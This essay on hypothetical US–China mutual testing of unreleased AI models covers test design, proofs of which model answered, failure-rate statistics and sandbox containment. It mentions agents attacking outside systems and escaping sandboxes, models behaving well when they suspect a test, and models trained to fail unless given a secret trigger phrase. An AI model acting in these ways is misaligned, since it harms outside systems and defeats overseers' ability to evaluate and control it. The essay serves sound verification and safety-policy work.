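In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. Nobody has run an equivalent test with AI models, so the details below are hypothetical.

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased Chinese model in Beijing. During the same two weeks, CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry, tests an unreleased American model in San Francisco. Both institutes want to know whether an agent that can't finish a task by permitted means will attack systems outside the exercise, as Mythos 5 did in July.

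Each developer chooses a model that it expects to release within about a month, so the visiting testers learn roughly when it will launch. A developer with a stronger model in its laboratory can keep it secret.

The institutes write 60 task templates together, and either can reject a template that touches on secrets. Just before the test, the visitors pick 30 at random and change details such as the layout of the simulated network. The host therefore can't train its model on the exact tasks, although it could still train the model to behave well in similar situations. The visitors also reveal which situations they consider likely to lead a model to misbehave.

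The host runs the model on its own offline computers. The visitors bring the testing software, and both sides read its source code before installation to check for backdoors. UK AISI's Inspect would be a natural choice because testers in both countries already use it. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let the observed country inspect a surveillance aircraft before its flight or supply its own aircraft. The host controls which model answers the test questions. Its staff can also see every task as it arrives, so the visitors cannot use questions they need to keep secret.

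The visitors run each of the 30 tasks ten times, for 300 runs. With a limit of 100 messages per run, they collect at most 30,000 answers, a fifth of the number DeepSeek allegedly took from Claude. They read the full records on screens in the host's building, but take home only the scores and short extracts that both sides have approved.

The model's written reasoning is harder to handle. The visitors need it to tell whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test, but it is also the material most useful for distillation. As a compromise, the host could show them the reasoning from every run in which the model broke a rule and from a random sample of the other runs. The visitors would remember some of what they read, but they wouldn't recall thousands of pages accurately enough to train a model on them.

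Both institutes then grade the same records, and if they disagree, they publish both grades. They might disagree, for example, about whether an agent that scanned an outside address was attacking it or had made a mistake.

Each institute writes its own report, and the host has a week to request cuts. As under METR's terms, the visitors may always state that the host removed something and whether their conclusion depended on it. Both reports come out on the same day, so neither side can see how its own model did before deciding what to publish about the other's. The host could still cut the most damaging evidence and call it a trade secret.

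After the launches, the visitors would repeat the tasks on the public versions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so the agreement would have to guarantee the Chinese institute an account.

Privacy-preserving software could let the visitors bring more sensitive questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot that the nonprofit OpenMined ran with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. It used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs approved code without letting the machine's owner see the data. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and questions, and both organisations approved the code. The real versions then went into the enclave, and only the results came out. The process took 28 minutes, almost all of it spent agreeing on the test, but the pilot used GPT-2, a very old model,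 and five rows of data. In March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research tests in which models, data or benchmarks stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The hardware would be a problem for a test with China. The pilot ran on an NVIDIA chip, and NVIDIA and Microsoft confirmed that the enclave was genuine. An organisation that both sides trust could do that check instead, but Chinese testers would still have to trust the American hardware.

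### Whether the host has shown the real model

A host might present a weaker model to make its industry look safer or to hide how far ahead it is. It could use an older version, limit how long the model can reason, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. It could also train the model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

If the developer later publishes the weights, visitors can catch a simple swap by downloading the model, repeating the tasks with the same settings and comparing the answers. A swap would be risky for a Chinese developer that publishes its weights a week after the test. A mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, since the developer might have kept training the model, but the developer would have to explain it.

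A closed model needs another method. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a developer commits to a particular model and then produces a cryptographic proof that this model gave a particular answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. In a hosted test, they would also let the host prove which model had answered without handing over the weights.

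FlashProve is a prototype with a computing overhead of 70 to 95 times (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Proving all 30,000 answers would take far too much computing. But if the host could prove any answer on request, the visitors could wait until the test was over and pick 30 answers at random. If another model had produced a tenth of the answers, the chance of catching at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. At 95 times the normal computing, the 30 proofs would take about as much as 2,850 ordinary answers, less than a tenth of the whole test.

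The proofs would not show that the developer had committed to the model it meant to sell. To show that, the developer would have to keep issuing proofs after the launch, using the same commitment. A proof also cannot reveal that a developer has trained its model to fail. It would only confirm that the model gave the poor answer.

To look for hidden abilities, the visitors could ask to train the model further on hacking tasks. This would require much deeper access and would reveal their best elicitation methods to the host. Even then, failing to find an ability would not prove that the model lacked it. The visitors therefore learn much more from a model's success in a hosted test than from its failure. If they watch a Chinese model break out of a simulated network, they can believe the result, because a developer can't easily fake success on tasks it hasn't seen.

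### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose the host is honest and the model behaves well in all 300 runs. If its true rate of bad behaviour is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The testers set the expression equal to 0.05 to find the highest failure rate compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. So a model that misbehaves about once in every 100 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing the whole test.

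A failure rate of 1 per cent would be very high for a widely used agent. If customers gave it a million tasks a day that resembled the test, it would misbehave in about 10,000 of them. For small rates, the upper limit on the failure rate after a set of clean runs is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. With up to 100 messages each, those runs could produce 3 million answers, and the developer would again have good reason to worry about distillation.

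The 300 runs in the example aren't fully independent either, because they repeat 30 tasks ten times each. If the model always did the same thing on a given task, the testers would have only 30 independent observations, and the limit would rise to about 9.5 per cent. They would learn more from 300 different tasks.

The calculation also applies only to situations like those tested. If an agent behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, even 30,000 clean runs may provide little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

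### The case against mutual testing

American critics can argue that the exchange would be unequal. CAISI can already download most leading Chinese models soon after launch and test them on its own machines, so it would mainly gain a few weeks' notice. Chinese testers would gain access to closed American models that they can't otherwise examine with the safeguards off. This imbalance would remain unless Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

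The diplomatic record is also poor. In 2015 the two countries agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, according to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A hosted test could fail for the same reason. If a model performed suspiciously badly, the visitors might accuse the host of weakening it on purpose, and the host could blame a software fault. China has also suspended unrelated talks during political crises, as it did after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

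Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate twelve possible topics for the dialogue. The seven who had been US officials thought only two were more likely than not to lead to productive talks: nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six who took part in unofficial talks were more optimistic about almost everything. The sample is tiny and drawn mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials know better than most how such negotiations fail.

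James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings panel in October that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he cited differing views of the risks and a lack of data, and suggested discussing standards and principles instead. His objection applies much more to hosted tests than to shared definitions.

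The most serious danger is false reassurance. A host government could choose the model to be tested and then present 300 clean runs as proof that its industry is safe, and a rival that had signed the report would find it awkward to object. Tests for hacking and weapons capabilities would also require testers to expose their best methods, and together these objections seem decisive for now. They are less persuasive for tests of whether people can keep control of a model.

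### Starting with loss of control or a neutral host

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Brookings panel that technical exchanges could improve safety without either side accepting binding limits. His examples were evaluating loss-of-control risks and testing models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. He also asked how to build sandboxes (closed environments for running agents) that would contain these models.

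Neither government benefits if its own agents escape, so each would want its rival's testers to contain the agents they test. Xiao gives an example from the summer, when an open model from Z.ai reportedly helped to contain the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The United States shared a safeguard with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could explain the locks without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues similarly consider it less risky to cooperate on evaluating monitoring and control systems than on evaluating the models themselves.

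The four topics that did best in Kimmel's poll on feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological and nuclear threats enabled by AI, biosecurity controls on models, the risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Loss of control was not among them. The two governments may find those four easier to discuss because both fear terrorists. But a joint test of a model's weapons knowledge would require some of the most secret questions either government has, whereas an escape test can use invented networks and companies. The testers would still have to keep some escape records private, because an attacker could learn from a record of how an agent broke out of its sandbox.

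A third country could host the tests so that neither rival controls the machine they run on. Singapore is a plausible candidate because it has its own testing software and has led joint exercises among national institutes. Its staff could receive secret questions from both sides, run them and report only the scores. METR played a similar role for the four American companies, though none of them had to send it their model weights.

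To let Singapore run an American model, the developer would have to ship the weights there or keep them in the US and offer API access. Shipping them would risk theft and could require a US export licence. With API access, the developer would again control which model answered, so Singapore would need something like FlashProve to detect a swap.

The obstacles are much smaller for an open-weight model about to be released. Moonshot would have risked little by sending Kimi K3's weights to Singapore a week before their planned release, and the testers would have known exactly which model they were running. An American developer preparing an open-weight release could do the same. Chinese testers would still get no early access to the closed GPT and Claude models, so Beijing might see little reason to take part.
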